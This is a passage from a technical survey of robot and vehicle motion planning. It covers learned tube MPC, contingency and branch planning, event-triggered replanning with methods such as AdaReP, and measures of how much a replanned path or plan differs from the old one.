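Several recent controllers estimate the disturbance bound from data instead of assuming it. In *Adaptive Tube MPC* (2026), the controller refines its description of the disturbances while it runs. On a simulated second-order system with disturbances of up to 0.1, its tubes were noticeably smaller than those of a robust controller that allowed for every possible disturbance throughout. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026) takes a similar approach to drone flight, using a regression model trained on recent flight data to predict disturbances over the planning horizon. The controller plans for three standard deviations either side of the prediction, a range that covers 99.7% of cases if the distribution is normal but is only guaranteed to cover 89% if the distribution is arbitrary.

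Other methods learn a model of the system and derive the tube from the model's possible errors. Lei, Siriya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees*, use least squares to estimate unknown parameters and a region that contains the true values with high probability. Their tube keeps its shape but can grow or shrink along the plan. They prove that, with high probability, the controller stays within its limits and remains stable, and they give a numerical example. *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems* (2026) derives a disturbance bound from the error of a learned model. This bound increases with the largest control input the designers allow, so a controller that acts more forcefully may need a wider tube.

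Most of this evidence comes from simulations of small systems, but in *Aerobatic maneuvers in insect-scale flapping-wing aerial robots*, Hsiao, Tagliabue and colleagues (2025) flew a real robot that weighs 750 milligrams and is 4 cm across. Tube MPC was too slow to control it directly, so they trained a small neural network to imitate the controller. They took extra training examples from inside the tube, which taught the network to return to the planned trajectory as well as follow it. The network needs only a few microseconds per update on a desktop computer.

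The robot then darted back and forth between two points. In still air, its typical distance from the planned trajectory was about 2.9 cm. This distance rose to 4.7 cm when the researchers added a 33% error to the conversion of commands into forces, and to 4.6 cm in a wind of 1.6 metres a second, roughly the robot's own top sustained speed. They gave the network no advance information about the wind. These are good results for such a light machine, but they don't prove that the robot will always stay in the tube. Hsiao and colleagues built the tube from simulations with sampled disturbances, and the neural network only approximates the controller it imitates.

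Data can't rule out a future disturbance larger than any measured so far. If a robot has measured 99 independent pushes from the same source, there is still a 1% chance that the next one will be the largest yet. The chance is probably much higher if the robot took all its measurements on a quiet Sunday and the next push comes on a busy Monday morning.

### Postponing the choice between routes

A tube around the left-hand route keeps the robot on the left of the pillar, but it doesn't determine whether the robot should go left. If the planner compares both routes from scratch at every step, each with its own tube, a small push can still change its choice when the routes are almost equally good.

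Contingency planning produces plans for several possible futures that all begin the same way. In *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles* (2019), a vehicle optimises a nominal plan and an emergency plan together, with the same first action required in both. It carries out that action and then optimises again, so it never has to choose between the two plans. The emergency plan can use a different model, such as one for an icy road.

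Keeping an emergency plan available reduces performance somewhat on ordinary days. Suppose the hospital robot has to stop at a junction. Travelling at 1 metre a second, it needs 1 m to brake on a dry floor but 2 m on a wet one. To be safe in both cases, it has to start braking 2 m away, so even on a dry floor it takes 4 seconds instead of 3 to cover those last 2 m. *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Linear Time-Varying Systems* (2021) describes a controller that gives up nominal performance where necessary to keep the emergency plan safe. The controller also has to optimise two trajectories instead of one at each step. Unlike a tube, an emergency plan prepares the robot only for the events that its designers listed.

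*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) describes a variant for vehicles that can't see around corners. The vehicle follows a hopeful plan only if it will still have a safe fallback at the next step, wherever the other road users might be. Otherwise it carries out the fallback stored one step earlier. The vehicle always has a safe fallback if it starts with one and doesn't underestimate where the others can go.

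Branch MPC extends the idea to a tree of plans that start with the same actions. In *An Efficient Risk-aware Branch MPC for Automated Driving* (2024), each branch covers a different behaviour of the surrounding vehicles, such as yielding or not yielding. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) describes how the planner can weight each branch by its probability. The branches can also represent different disturbances. In *Parallel-in-Time Nonlinear Optimal Control via GPU-native Sequential Convex Programming* (2026), a simulated quadrotor flies through a crosswind using a planner that optimises a plan for each of 15 wind scenarios on a graphics processor, with the same first action in every plan.

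When two plans are nearly tied, a shared trunk lets the planner delay choosing between them. If the routes to the two lifts share the first 30 m of corridor, the robot can commit to those 30 m and choose a lift later, even if the estimates of which queue is shorter keep changing on the way.

Designers must decide how long the trunk, the segment shared by all branches, should be. According to the review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), branching early is risky if the vehicle can't yet determine which future it is in. Branching late makes the vehicle too cautious, because the same actions have to suit conflicting futures for longer. If the branches never separate within the horizon, the vehicle has a single fixed plan that must work in every future. Some planners branch where the predicted trajectories start to diverge, and others wait until the predictions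 are statistically distinguishable. *CoPlanner* (2025) uses a learned generative model to propose shared segments and several continuations for each, then looks for a plan that works across those continuations.

Planning with trees quickly becomes slow. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) simulates a car overtaking on a motorway among four other vehicles, each with two possible intentions, which makes 16 combinations. A planner with a single branching point failed to complete the manoeuvre in the time allowed. With four branching points, the car overtook safely, but the median planning time was 2.14 seconds per step. A car at 100 km/h covers about 60 m in that time. Extra branching points helped in some simulated interactions but not all.

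Branching also works only if the uncertainty is resolved before the robot has to choose. If the two lifts still look equally good when the robot reaches the junction, it has to pick one, and it may turn back after the next estimate of the queues.

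## Replanning only when a trigger fires

A robot that re-estimates the queues every second could turn back at any update, even if nothing important has changed. It could instead keep its plan until a measurement triggers replanning. PLANEX worked this way in the early 1970s, calling the STRIPS planner only when none of its lists of conditions held. Control engineers proposed a version with numerical triggers in the late 1990s.

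A periodic controller measures the state and computes a new action at fixed intervals. An event-triggered controller computes a new action only when an event trigger fires, which happens when the measurements meet a specified condition. A self-triggered controller uses its model at each update to calculate when the next update must happen, so it doesn't need to read its sensors until then.

*Periodic Event-Triggered Control Based on State Feedback* (Heemels, Donkers and Teel) gives the usual argument against updating at fixed intervals, which is that computing new actions is wasteful while no disturbance acts and the system is behaving as it should. If the measurements travel over a shared wireless network, needless updates also use bandwidth and drain batteries.

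### A threshold that shrinks near the target

The standard trigger compares the present state x with x̂, the state at the last update, and fires when

|x̂ − x| > σ|x|,

where σ is a fixed fraction. Suppose the corridor robot now steers continuously. Its sideways speed, in metres a second, equals its last measured offset in metres, and σ is 0.25. Starting 1 m from the centre line, it moves inwards at 1 m/s. After 0.2 seconds it is 0.8 m out. The difference of 0.2 m has reached a quarter of the present offset, so the trigger fires and the robot slows to 0.8 m/s. The next update comes 0.2 seconds later, at 0.64 m.

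Because x̂ stays within 25% of x, the robot always heads for the centre line at between 75% and 125% of the speed that a fresh measurement would give. With a constant threshold of 20 cm instead, a robot 5 cm to the left of the line could still be acting on a measurement of 15 cm to the right, and would then be moving away from the line.

A larger σ saves more updates but makes the control worse. Heemels and colleagues tested the trigger on an unstable system with two state variables, checking it every 0.05 time units. They could prove stability for σ up to 0.2425, and without disturbances the updates were then at least 0.15 time units apart. They also tested a similar trigger that compares control inputs instead of states. With σ at 0.2 and a disturbance, the gaps between updates ranged from 0.05 to 0.85 time units, so the controller sometimes went sixteen checks in a row without an update.

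### Why updates need a minimum spacing

A threshold that shrinks to zero at the target can require infinitely many updates. Suppose the robot is 1 cm to the left of the line, and a slope pushes it to the right at 10 cm a second. With σ at 0.25, the trigger fires each time the offset falls by a fifth. This takes about 18 milliseconds from 1 cm, 2 milliseconds from 1 mm, and 0.2 milliseconds from 0.1 mm. The intervals shrink so quickly that the trigger would have to fire infinitely many times before the robot reached the line, in less than a tenth of a second. Engineers call this Zeno behaviour, after the Greek philosopher who divided a race into infinitely many, ever-shorter stages.

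A gentler slope still produces the same infinite series of events, spread over a longer time. *On minimum inter-event times in event-triggered control* (2013) shows that several popular triggers can't guarantee any positive minimum time between events once there are disturbances, however small. Measurement noise can have the same effect. No computer can keep up with events that come arbitrarily close together, so a design that seems to need few updates may be impossible to run.

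The simplest way to keep the trigger from firing too often is to check it only at fixed intervals, which Heemels and colleagues call periodic event-triggered control. If the robot checks twenty times a second, its updates are at least 0.05 seconds apart, regardless of disturbances. Periodic checking also suits ordinary digital hardware, whereas continuous checking needs dedicated analogue electronics. The stability proof has to allow for delayed detection, because the deviation can pass the threshold just after one check and keep growing until the next. In the worst case, the trigger fires at every check and the robot computes as much as it would under periodic control.

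Designers can also add a constant to the threshold, so that a deviation always takes some time to reach it, or impose a minimum wait after each update. *Adaptive Event-Triggered MPC for Linear Parameter-Varying Systems with State Delays, Actuator Saturation* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) classifies triggers with such a wait as "compound".

### Event-triggered MPC step by step

MPC supplies a better yardstick than the last measurement, because each plan comes with a prediction for every step. A robot that has moved 3 m since its last update has no reason to replan if the plan was to move 3 m. Event-triggered MPC therefore works as follows:

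1. Measure the state, optimise a plan and store it together with the predicted states.
2. Carry out the next action and measure the new state.
3. Compute the gap between the measured state and the stored prediction for that step.
4. If the gap exceeds the threshold or the plan has run out, return to step 1. Otherwise return to step 2.

Consider a system in which each step magnifies the state by 10%:

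x⁺ = 1.1x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1.

The prediction uses the same actions but leaves out w, so the deviation follows e⁺ = 1.1e + w. The deviation starts at zero and is at most 0.1 after one step, 0.21 after two and 0.331 after three. A trigger with a threshold of 0.3 therefore can't fire before the third step. If the disturbance never exceeds 0.05, it can't fire before the fifth.

The trigger often fires much later. If pushes of 0.1 alternate between left and right, they nearly cancel, and the deviation doesn't pass 0.3 until step 19. A self-triggered controller can't take advantage of this cancellation, because to guarantee that the deviation stays within 0.3, it has to assume the worst case and schedule its next update after two steps. But it doesn't need to measure anything at the first step.

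Replanning only when the trigger fires requires a larger safety margin. A deviation of exactly 0.3 doesn't fire the trigger, and it can grow to 1.1 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.43 one step later. The planner must therefore stay 0.43 away from any hard limit, compared with 0.1 if it replans at every step. *Event-Triggered Model Predictive Control of Discrete-Time Linear Systems Subject to Disturbances* (Lehmann, Henriksson and Johansson) proves more generally that its controller eventually keeps the state within a region that designers can compute from the disturbance bound and the event threshold.

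Correcting the deviation between replans, as in tube MPC, would reduce the margin. If the robot corrects half the deviation at each step, the deviation follows e⁺ = 0.6e + w and never exceeds 0.25. The trigger then fires only if the disturbances are larger than the designers assumed, which is a good reason to replan.

Waiting to replan can also improve control. In Teel's example, a disturbance of 0.001 makes a controller fail if it replans at every step, but not if it finishes each two-step plan. With a trigger threshold of 0.01, the controller finishes its plans because the deviation after the first step is too small to fire the trigger.

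### Other conditions to check

A trigger can add up the gap over time instead of comparing only the latest gap with a constant. Sun, Chen and Shi (2018) do this in *Integral-Type Event-Triggered Model Predictive Control of Nonlinear Systems with Additive Disturbance*, which lowers the average update rate. A single faulty sensor reading then contributes little, but a small, persistent drift eventually fires the trigger.

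Zhong and colleagues designed a trigger that lets the deviation briefly exceed its limit after a period of close tracking. The controller keeps an internal variable that decays by a fixed percentage per step. When the squared deviation is below a set fraction of the squared state, the controller adds the difference to this variable. When the squared deviation is above that fraction, the controller subtracts the excess. The trigger fires only when the excess, multiplied by a constant, is larger than the variable. In a simulated industrial electric heater, this reduced the number of messages between the sensor and the controller.

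The controller also affects how often the trigger fires, because a controller that reacts strongly to small changes produces commands that go out of date sooner. In *Neural Event-Triggered Control with Optimal Scheduling*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a neural-network controller to make the shortest gap between firings as long as possible. Their trigger fires when the loss of progress towards the target caused by an outdated measurement reaches a fixed share of the current value of a learned Lyapunov function. On a simulated chaotic system, this controller needed far fewer updates than a network trained for stability alone. With the same kind of trigger, the other network made the system oscillate violently around the target.

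### Setting a budget instead of a threshold

A threshold doesn't tell designers how much computation they will need. In the system above, 0.3 can mean an update every three steps or every nineteen, depending on the disturbances. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Event-Triggered Model Predictive Coverage Control with Average Update-Rate Regulation*, let designers choose the average number of steps between updates, α, and adjust the threshold to match. After each update, the controller sets

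new threshold = old threshold + η(α − j),

where j is the number of steps since the previous update and η is a small constant. If α is 5 and η is 0.01, an update after three steps raises the threshold from 0.3 to 0.32, and an update after eight lowers it to 0.27. The threshold can become negative, which simply forces an update at the next step. A maximum interval keeps the controller from running past the end of its plan.

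The proof that the average comes out right is short. Adding up all the changes after i updates and k steps gives

k/i = α + (first threshold − present threshold)/(ηi).

Zhu and colleagues prove that the threshold stays within fixed bounds if the deviation can't become arbitrarily large within the first α steps of a plan. The last term therefore shrinks to zero as updates accumulate. The proof doesn't require knowing how the disturbances are distributed.

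In a simulated nonlinear system with a target of 5.5 steps, the average after 1,000 steps was between 5.39 and 5.70, depending on the first threshold. Zhu and colleagues also tried 36 fixed thresholds on the same system. The update rate hardly changed across wide ranges and then jumped, so designers who tune a fixed threshold by hand may be unable to reach a particular rate.

In the main test, five simulated robots spread out over a square 10 m wide to watch three important regions, one of which moves back and forth in bursts. Each run lasts 1,200 steps, and the target is 200 updates. The fixed threshold was tuned to produce about 200 updates when the region moved at 0.6 m/s. When the region moved at 1 m/s instead, the robots averaged 266.7 updates over ten starting positions with the fixed threshold and 204.7 with the adaptive one.

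A fixed schedule would have made exactly 200 updates, so Zhu and colleagues also checked whether the updates came at useful moments. In all ten runs, the adaptive trigger gave better coverage than evenly spaced schedules with the same number of updates. In ten more runs, with an initial threshold of zero, it made 208.1 updates on average and cut the coverage cost by 5%. The gain is modest and comes from a simulation without disturbances.

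Under this rule, larger disturbances bring updates sooner, so the controller raises its threshold and tolerates larger errors just when disturbances are greatest. Zhu and colleagues rely on the underlying MPC to keep the robot stable and within its limits. A fixed computing budget may require raising the threshold, but a designer who cares more about errors than about computation would want to lower it as disturbances grow.

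### AdaReP

In *AdaReP* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the threshold does move the other way. AdaReP is meant to reduce the computation needed to plan with a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action. A planner typically tries out many action sequences on the network, so each round of planning takes many queries. AdaReP adds a layer that determines when to replan, without retraining the network.

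At each step it measures the deviation d between the observed state and the prediction. It also estimates how sensitive the system currently is, by dividing the change in the state by the size of the action that caused it (plus a small constant, in case the action is almost zero). Both numbers are averages over the last few steps. The threshold is then

ε = ε₀ exp(−α_δ d) exp(−α_L L̂),

where L̂ is the estimated sensitivity, and ε₀, α_δ and α_L are constants that the designers tune. AdaReP replans if the latest deviation exceeds this threshold or the plan runs out.

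With ε₀ = 0.3, α_δ = 2, α_L = 0.5 and an average deviation of 0.1, the threshold is about 0.15 at a sensitivity of 1, so a deviation of 0.1 doesn't trigger replanning. At a sensitivity of 3, the threshold falls to about 0.055, and the same deviation triggers replanning. When a robot arm pushed a door open, Cheng and colleagues observed that AdaReP replanned more often near the hinge than further out, because a small arm movement near the hinge turns the door a long way.

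To justify the formula, they derive bounds on regret, the difference between the controller's total cost and the lowest possible cost C with perfect knowledge of the future. For each controller, the regret grows no faster than √(CB) + B, up to a constant factor, and only B differs:

| When the controller replans | B |
|---|---|
| Every m steps | m(L⁽ᵐ⁾)²E |
| When the deviation exceeds a fixed ε | L²(E + εE + ε²T) |
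| AdaReP | L²E + (ε₀/α_L²)(ε₀ + 1/α_δ)T |

Here T is the number of steps, and E is the total prediction error of the plans in use. L is the most that one step can magnify a small error, and L⁽ᵐ⁾ is the most that a run of up to m steps can.

A fixed replanning schedule works poorly when errors compound. If each step can magnify an error by a factor of 1.1, the factor multiplying E is 1.2 when the controller replans at every step and 67 when it replans at every tenth. A fixed threshold keeps large deviations from compounding for long, but L² multiplies the tolerance ε as well as the prediction error. A threshold that is harmless in a calm phase can therefore be harmful in a sensitive one. AdaReP lowers its threshold exponentially as sensitivity rises. This outweighs the growth of L², so L no longer multiplies the tolerance in AdaReP's bound.

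These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that AdaReP always has the lowest regret. The fixed-threshold bound includes an ε²T term even for a perfect model, where outcomes would always match the predictions. AdaReP's bound applies to an idealised version in which the estimated sensitivity is never less than a fixed fraction of the true one, and the visible deviation is never less than a fixed fraction of the stale plan's overall prediction error. The second assumption can't strictly hold just after a replan, when the deviation is zero by construction but the new plan's predictions may already be wrong.

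The experimental evidence is more persuasive. On 30 simulated control tasks, AdaReP cut queries by 54.5% and running time by about half, with nearly the same average score as replanning at every step. On RoboDesk, a simulated desk where a robot pushes buttons and opens drawers, Cheng and colleagues tuned each method to lose at most two percentage points of success. AdaReP then needed fewer queries than the fixed schedules and fixed thresholds. It used 59.2% fewer queries than replanning at every step with one video-prediction model and 34.9% fewer with another.

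They also tested AdaReP on a real robot arm, with ten trials of each task:

| Task | Successes, replanning every step | Successes, AdaReP | Queries, replanning every step | Queries, AdaReP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door to 90° | 9 | 9 | 159,000 | 14,000 |
| Open a door to 180° | 6 | 7 | 198,000 | 24,000 |
| Slide a T-shaped block | 8 | 8 | 345,000 | 60,000 |
| Rotate the block | 6 | 7 | 407,000 | 64,000 |
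| Slide and rotate the block | 5 | 5 | 834,000 | 115,000 |

AdaReP succeeded in 36 of 50 trials, compared with 34 of 50 for replanning at every step, and used over 80% fewer queries on every task. The 95% confidence intervals for the success rates are 58% to 83% and 54% to 79%, so 50 trials are too few to tell which controller succeeds more often, but they make a large loss of reliability unlikely. The per-task query counts compare AdaReP only with replanning at every step, so they don't show how many queries a well-chosen fixed schedule would have saved.

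The arm also had unusually clear information about its surroundings. A motion-capture system tracked a few points on the door or block, so the deviation was a difference between positions. In the image-based tests, it was a difference between features that a neural network extracted from the images. When Cheng and colleagues added noise or blur to the images, these features changed even if the prediction of the state was perfect. AdaReP counted the change as a deviation and replanned unnecessarily. The success rate stayed about the same, but much of the saving disappeared.

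Averaging over more steps reduces these false alarms but slows the response. Windows of 8 to 16 steps worked well. Windows of 1 to 5 steps made replanning erratic, and much longer ones made it sluggish.

All of these savings are averages. Under large disturbances, AdaReP goes back to replanning at almost every step, so a robot's computer must still be fast enough to do that. A trigger can save energy or free the computer for other work in quiet periods.

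### News that causes no deviation

Suppose the east lift breaks down while the hospital robot is in the third-floor corridor, exactly where its plan predicted. The trigger doesn't fire because the robot hasn't deviated from its plan, so the robot finds the fault only when it reaches the lift door. It will also keep its plan if the ward cancels the test or a porter opens a shortcut. A push fires the trigger whether it moves the robot closer to its goal or farther away.

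Zhu and colleagues had this problem with their moving region. Their simulated robots followed their predictions perfectly, so the prediction error was always zero. With a fixed threshold, a trigger based on that error alone would have fired only when the maximum interval of 15 steps expired, or 80 times per run. The adaptive threshold would still have kept the average close to one update every six steps, but neither threshold would have timed updates to the region's movements. They therefore made the trigger respond to the largest of three distances: how far any robot has moved since the last update, how far any robot is from its predicted position, and how far the centre of importance has shifted within any robot's zone, which changes as soon as the region moves.

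This works because the designers knew what could change and the robots could observe it at every step. AdaReP's trigger has no term for such changes, and its theory doesn't cover the broken lift. The lift makes the plan's predictions for later steps wrong, so the visible deviation understates the plan's overall error. The regret bound depends on the assumption that this doesn't happen.

It is easier to detect that the current plan has become worse than that an alternative has become better. When the robot learns that the lift is out of service, it can recalculate the arrival time of its stored plan, which usually takes much less computation than searching for a new plan. Some event-triggered controllers compare costs instead of states, according to Zhong and colleagues, but a shortcut leaves the cost of the stored plan unchanged. To find out that the shortcut is better, the robot has to evaluate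 routes outside its plan, which is already a large part of replanning.

This problem has partial remedies. If the robot rejected the west lift only because a queue made it 40 seconds slower than the chosen route, it can record that reason and replan when the queue clears. It can also set an age limit on its plans, which amounts to periodic replanning at a slower rate, so that it looks for unforeseen opportunities every few minutes even when all is going well.

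### Fewer changes, but not smaller ones

A trigger reduces switching between near-equal options mainly because the robot replans less often. The robot with two nearly tied lift routes changed its route about 34 times in 100 replans. If a trigger cuts the number of replans to 20, the robot changes its route about seven times and loses about 40 seconds instead of 3.4 minutes.

However, each change of plan is as large as before, because when the trigger fires, the controller optimises from the present state without considering the old plan. A robot that has drifted slightly to the right of the pillar's centre line may abandon its route to the left for one to the right that is only 2.5 mm shorter. Anyone who has cleared the left side for it then has to move.

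When the best plan varies smoothly with the state, waiting to replan makes each change to the plan larger. In the corridor, the first shift of a new plan is 8/13 of the measured offset. A robot that replans after a 10 cm push therefore changes that shift by about 6 cm, while one that waits for a 30 cm deviation changes it by about 18 cm.

The regret bounds don't cover flips either, because Cheng and colleagues assume that a small change in the starting state changes the optimal plan by at most a proportional amount. This assumption holds in an empty corridor but fails at the pillar, where moving the robot 2 cm can shift the best path by a metre. A trigger only determines when the controller chooses a new plan, so to prevent such a flip, the controller has to give the old plan some weight in that choice, for instance through a switching margin.

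## Measuring how much a plan has changed

A planner that prefers new plans close to its old one has to measure how much each new plan differs from the old one. Researchers who compare planners need such a measure too. There are several ways to calculate the difference, and they can rank the same two new plans in opposite orders.

### Counting the actions that differ

The best-known measure comes from Fox and colleagues. It counts the actions that appear in only one of the two plans:

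D(P, P′) = |P \ P′| + |P′ \ P|.

|P \ P′| is the number of actions in the old plan P that are missing from the new plan P′. If the hospital robot takes the west lift instead of the east lift and changes nothing else, the plan loses one action and gains another, so the distance is 2.

Talamadupula and colleagues also use the first term alone, which counts the dropped actions. This suits a robot that must warn other agents, since they can only have relied on actions in the old plan. A robot that must explain its new plan to a supervisor needs both terms, because the supervisor will also ask about added actions.

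Both versions treat a slightly altered action as a completely different one. Goldman, Kuter and Freedman (2020), in *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning*, use a finer measure, the normalised compression distance. A compression program shortens a text by exploiting repetition, so two similar plans written one after the other take up little more space than one. If C is the compressed length and PP′ is the two plans joined together, the distance is

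(C(PP′) − min{C(P), C(P′)}) / max{C(P), C(P′)}.

A compression-based distance is close to 0 for nearly identical plans and close to 1 for unrelated ones. An action that differs only in the name of the lift adds little to the distance. However, the result depends on the compression program, and a supervisor will find "0.3" harder to interpret than "two actions".

### The order of the steps

The action-set distance ignores the order of actions. Suppose the robot plans to deliver blood to an operating theatre and then clean linen to a ward. If it swaps the two deliveries, the distance between the old and new plans is zero, although a surgeon may now have to wait twenty minutes for the blood.

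Edit distance takes order into account. It is the smallest number of single-step insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one plan into the other. Let E(i, j) be the distance between the first i steps of the old plan and the first j steps of the new one. Then

E(i, j) = min{E(i−1, j) + 1, E(i, j−1) + 1, E(i−1, j−1) + c},

where c is 0 if step i of the old plan matches step j of the new one, and 1 otherwise. The three options are to delete a step, to insert one, and to keep or replace one. The calculation starts from E(i, 0) = i and E(0, j) = j.

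Patrón and Birch (2009), in *Plan proximity*, use a related measure based on the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of steps that both plans contain in the same order, possibly with other steps in between. The distance between two plans is the number of steps in either plan that are not in that subsequence.

For example, an old plan a, b, c, d, e might have two possible replacements. One swaps a and b, and the other replaces e with a new action f.

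| Measure | b, a, c, d, e | a, b, c, d, f |
|---|---|---|
| Action-set distance | 0 | 2 |
| Edit distance | 2 | 1 |
| Steps outside the longest common subsequence | 2 | 2 |
| Edit distance on the first two steps | 2 | 0 |

The swapped plan contains the same actions as the old plan, so its action-set distance is 0, but it takes two edits to produce. Replacing e with f takes one edit, but the action-set distance counts both the removed action and the added one. The swapped plan is therefore closer to the old plan than the plan with f is by action-set distance, but further from it by edit distance. Patrón and Birch's measure gives both plans the same score.

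None of these rankings is right in general. If a and b are "message the laboratory" and "leave the ward", swapping them hardly matters, but replacing e, "hand the samples over at the hatch", with "leave the samples at reception" matters a good deal. If a and b are instead the blood and linen tasks, swapping them could be the more serious change.

The last row of the table helps detect plan churn because the robot is about to carry out its first steps but may well replan before it reaches the later ones. Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, measures churn by counting replans in a sliding time window and calculating how much each one changes the start of the plan, as an edit distance divided by the plan's length. For the first two steps, this fraction is 1 for the swapped plan and 0 for the other.

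A comparison between a robot's old and new plans has to leave out the steps the robot has already completed. Otherwise, a robot that has finished step a and goes on to b, c, d and e as planned appears to have changed its plan by one step.

Different steps can also lead to the same result, so Patrón and Birch add a comparison of the final states that the two plans should produce. Their overall score is

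1 − αDₚ − (1 − α)Dₛ,

where Dₚ is their plan distance divided by the combined length of the plans, Dₛ is the share of facts that differ between the final states, and α is normally 0.5. Because Dₛ is a share of all the facts in the model, it can be very small. If the model has a thousand facts and the robot ends up in the wrong building, two facts change and the score falls by only 0.001.

*Planning with Minimal Disruption* (Pozanco, Morales and colleagues, 2026) counts the facts that differ between the initial state and the final one, so it needs no old plan for comparison. In its example, a truck can deliver two packages in two equally efficient ways. The plan that returns the truck to its starting point changes four facts, and the other changes six. This measure suits a robot that should leave the ward as it found it, but it doesn't detect when the robot drops a plan that others know about.

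### Distances between trajectories

A plan for a vehicle is often a list of positions rather than named actions, and two such lists rarely match exactly. The Hausdorff distance between trajectories P and Q is

d(P, Q) = max{maxₚ min_q |p − q|, max_q minₚ |p − q|},

where p and q are points on P and Q. For each point on one trajectory, it finds the nearest point on the other and keeps the largest of these gaps. It then does the same in the other direction and takes the larger result. The robot's two paths round the pillar are 0.99 m apart by this measure, because the turning point of each is that far from the nearest part of the other.

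In *Don't Shake the Wheel*, Song, Jia and colleagues (2025) present MomAD, a driving planner that uses the Hausdorff distance to pick the candidate trajectory closest to the previous one. They prefer this to comparing trajectories point by point, which they consider too sensitive to local variations, particularly in turns.

However, the Hausdorff distance ignores timing. If a robot that moves at 1 m/s postpones its trip along a corridor by ten seconds, it passes through the same points as before, so the distance is zero. But while the old and new trips overlap in time, the robot is 10 m behind where its old plan would have put it. A porter who meant to cross behind the robot could now walk into it.

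To evaluate planners, Song and colleagues use a different metric, Trajectory Prediction Consistency (TPC), which compares positions at the same moments:

TPC = (1/N) √(Σ (Tₜ − Tₜ₋₁)² · M).

Tₜ and Tₜ₋₁ are the new and previous trajectories, and N is the number of recorded trajectories in the test set. M is a mask that leaves out moments covered by only one of the two plans. Each plan gives positions relative to the car, which moves between plans, so both are first converted to the same coordinates. The result is in metres, and lower is better.

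As printed, the formula takes a single square root over the whole test set and then divides by N, so a larger test set would give a lower score even if the plans changed just as much. MomAD's published score for one-second plans is 0.32 m on 680 samples of turning cars. If that score came from the printed formula, the planned positions would typically have jumped by several metres between updates, which is hard to believe. The published scores are probably averages of the distances between old and new planned positions. For example, if the old plan puts the car 5, 10 and 15 m down the road at three successive moments and the new plan puts it at 5, 11 and 17 m, the distances are 0, 1 and 2 m, and the average is 1 m.

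An average over a test set can hide the abrupt changes that matter most. A planner that shifts its trajectory by 1 cm in 99 updates and by 5 m in the hundredth has an average shift of about 6 cm. A planner that shifts its trajectory by 6 cm every time has the same average, but passengers would probably never notice its changes. Reporting the largest change, or the share of changes above half a metre, would distinguish the two planners.

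### Bookings and commitments

None of these measures takes account of who relies on the plan. One remedy is to list the arrangements in the old plan and count how many survive. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, do this for travel itineraries. They divide an itinerary into slots, such as the flight on a given route, the hotel in a given city or the attractions on a given day, and calculate

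preservation = unchanged slots / slots in the old plan.

The number of edits is another measure of how much a plan has changed. If a traveller replaces all three museums planned for Tuesday, that counts as three edits but only one lost slot, because the museums share a slot. The preservation rate doesn't change when the new plan adds arrangements in slots that the old plan didn't have.

Babli, Sapena and Onaindia (2023), in *Plan Commitment*, instead measure whether the new plan uses the same objects as the old one, on the grounds that other agents may be counting on them. To compare a new action with an old one, they give one point for each of the old action's objects that the new action also uses, or half a point if it uses only another object of the same type. A further point goes to actions of the same kind. They divide the total s by u, the number of distinct objects and action names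 in the pair. The commitment distance of the new plan is

c(P′, P) = average over new actions of [minimum over old actions of (1 − s/u)].

Suppose a plan has a driver load a package into a truck at a depot, and the new plan uses a different truck. The package, driver, depot and kind of action each count 1 because they match, and the trucks count 0.5 because they are of the same type, so s is 4.5. There are five distinct objects and one action name, so u is 6 and the distance is 0.25. If the driver changes too, the distance rises to 0.43. In Babli and colleagues' five-step example, the action-set distance is 10 whether or not the driver changes along with the truck, because every action involves the truck.

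They also show that a plan with a smaller action-set distance can do more harm. One agent plans to take a package by van to a city, where a second agent will use the van to carry it on to a village that trucks can't reach. The first agent then loses its driver, and the van turns up in another village nearby. A replacement driver can either load a truck immediately, for an action-set distance of 10 from the original plan, or fetch the van first, for a distance of 14. Using the truck leaves the second agent without a van, and that agent loses 368 units of time. The commitment distance correctly favours the van plan, which scores 0.40 against 0.57 for the truck plan.

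Babli and colleagues then ran 60 simulated trials with two agents. The second agent's plan failed in 42 trials when the first agent replanned from scratch, in 41 when it repaired its plan to keep the old actions, and in 19 when it repaired its plan to keep the old objects. They designed the test problems so that the agents would interfere with each other. Each method also ran on a different planner, so the measure may not account for the whole difference.

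A bad plan can also have a low commitment distance. Because the distance is an average over the new plan's actions, a planner can lower it by adding pointless actions that resemble those in the old plan. Babli and colleagues found that a search guided by this distance sometimes added such actions, so they made their planner alternate between this search and one for short plans.

### Restarting, staying similar and keeping promises

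Talamadupula and colleagues argue that restarting, staying similar to the old plan and honouring commitments are three different problems, although planning researchers had often worked as if solving one would more or less solve the others. Staying similar preserves the old plan's actions, but other agents usually rely on a fact, such as a package being at the packing station, regardless of which action makes it true.

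One experiment tested whether one aim can stand in for another by giving all three to the same planner. For similarity, the planner received a goal to include each action from the old plan. For commitments, it received a goal for each fact that other agents might rely on. The planner could miss these soft goals at a penalty of one point each, since the change in the world might have made some of them impossible. Restarting added no goals.

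The test problems came from a simulated warehouse in which forklifts and transports carried packages from shelves to packers. Packages fell off and vehicles broke down at random, and a tow truck had to take broken vehicles to a garage. The commitments were facts such as "this forklift is holding that package" or "this package has reached the packer". The 48 problems had between 1 and 12 packages each, and the planner had 90 minutes per problem.

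Each method did best on the measure it aimed to improve. Restarting was orders of magnitude faster than the other two, and the search for similar plans was especially slow. That search produced the most similar plans, whether measured by dropped actions alone or by the full action-set distance. But it generally broke the most commitments, even more than restarting, which did not consider them at all.

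Talamadupula and colleagues give two reasons why a new plan that is similar to the old one may not preserve commitments. Even the most similar plan has to differ somewhere, and it may drop the actions that created the commitments. The actions it keeps may also no longer have the same effect, because the world has changed. For example, if a package has fallen off a transport, driving the transport to the packer as planned will not deliver the package.

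This is good evidence that plan similarity doesn't reliably protect commitments, but it comes from one planner and one warehouse, which the researchers designed themselves. They also gave every commitment the same weight, whether or not breaking it would have delayed anyone. We can't infer much about dedicated repair programs from the speed comparison, because this planner started every search from scratch.

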